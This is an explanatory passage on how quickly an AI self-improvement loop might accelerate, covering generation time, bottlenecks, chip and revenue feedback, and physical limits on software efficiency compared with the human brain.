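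An AI may not need a month to do a month of human work. Epoch estimates that a person thinks 45,000 words a day, which is about 1.35 million words in 30 days. Eth and Davidson assume that each copy of a model produces about ten words a second, so one copy would produce that many words in about 38 hours. This speed helps with work that is mostly thinking, but not when the project includes a three-week training run or a laboratory experiment.

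Researchers can also look for short tests that predict long-term performance, as the hypothetical research agent did when it replaced its ten-minute trials with forty-minute ones. But the agent had first needed full-length runs to discover that early results could be misleading.

Training the next model adds another delay, which may last months. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient, so AI researchers could keep shortening them. Ord accepts that the time they take could fall a lot but thinks it highly unlikely that it could approach zero. The time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, ranges from seconds for a change to a scaffold to months for a new training method and decades for a new way of making chips. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of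 improvements soon.

Generation time matters because the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in steps, and a finite number of steps can't make capability infinite. In the earlier example of runaway improvement, the doublings took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so capability would in theory become infinite after two years. If each doubling needs a new generation, and each generation takes at least one month, capability is only 32 times its original level after two years. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every month.

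Ord therefore thinks growth that keeps accelerating without approaching infinity at a fixed date (a Type I explosion) is more likely than the equation alone would imply. An example is a process that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Even at a constant growth rate, capability that doubled every month would be 4,096 times greater after a year. He adds that even a one-time tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

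### Faster progress in only some abilities

AI research may speed up unevenly. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. A thousandfold improvement would still leave just over 50, because the other step uses 50 by itself, so the overall gain can never reach twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved step takes up almost all the computing. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to improve that step too.

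If models became very good at AI research but remained poor at most other jobs, as Patel thinks they might, the loop could keep running, but much less of the acceleration would reach the wider economy.

Data could cause this kind of split. Transformer points out that AI can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers check out, but this is much harder where answers are hard to verify. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". They think filtering the text for a model's initial training brings a one-time gain, while AI might keep producing practice tasks for later training. The split would be temporary if a narrow system discovered a learning method that works for many kinds of task.

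### Adding chips and revenue to the loop

So far, this section has assumed a fixed number of chips. In practice, better AI earns more money, and companies spend much of it on more chips. AI could also help design chips and run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that improves only software, one that also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that also includes chip production. According to the paper, the first two are more likely than not to accelerate after full automation, and the third is very likely to do so eventually.

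A software loop with an r below 1 could still accelerate as part of a larger loop. The additional chips would not count as an outside input if AI designed, made and paid for them. But the larger loop is much slower, because building factories and power stations takes years. Governments and local residents can also stop it more easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

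### How far acceleration could go

Any acceleration has to end, because a given chip can do only so much useful work. In the growth equation, r would fall as software approached that limit. Eth and Davidson say it is very uncertain how far away the limit is, and that software might improve enormously before reaching it.

The human brain gives a rough sense of scale. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. At that rate, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many. Closing that gap would require nine doublings of efficiency. In the example with λ = 1.2, those doublings would take five and a half years, with the last taking about four months.

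The comparison is very loose. Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the gap could be anything from 5-fold to 50,000-fold. The brain also starts with structure from evolution, so the comparison understates the computation behind its learning. But there is no reason to think the brain is the most efficient learner possible, so software might become much more efficient than the brain.

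Ord warns against assuming that the loop would continue to the limits of physics. Neural networks and silicon chips may each have a lower ceiling than some alternative. The system may lack data about skills that people have never written down, or become too complicated for its own researchers to improve. Two loops that started from different systems could therefore stop at very different levels.
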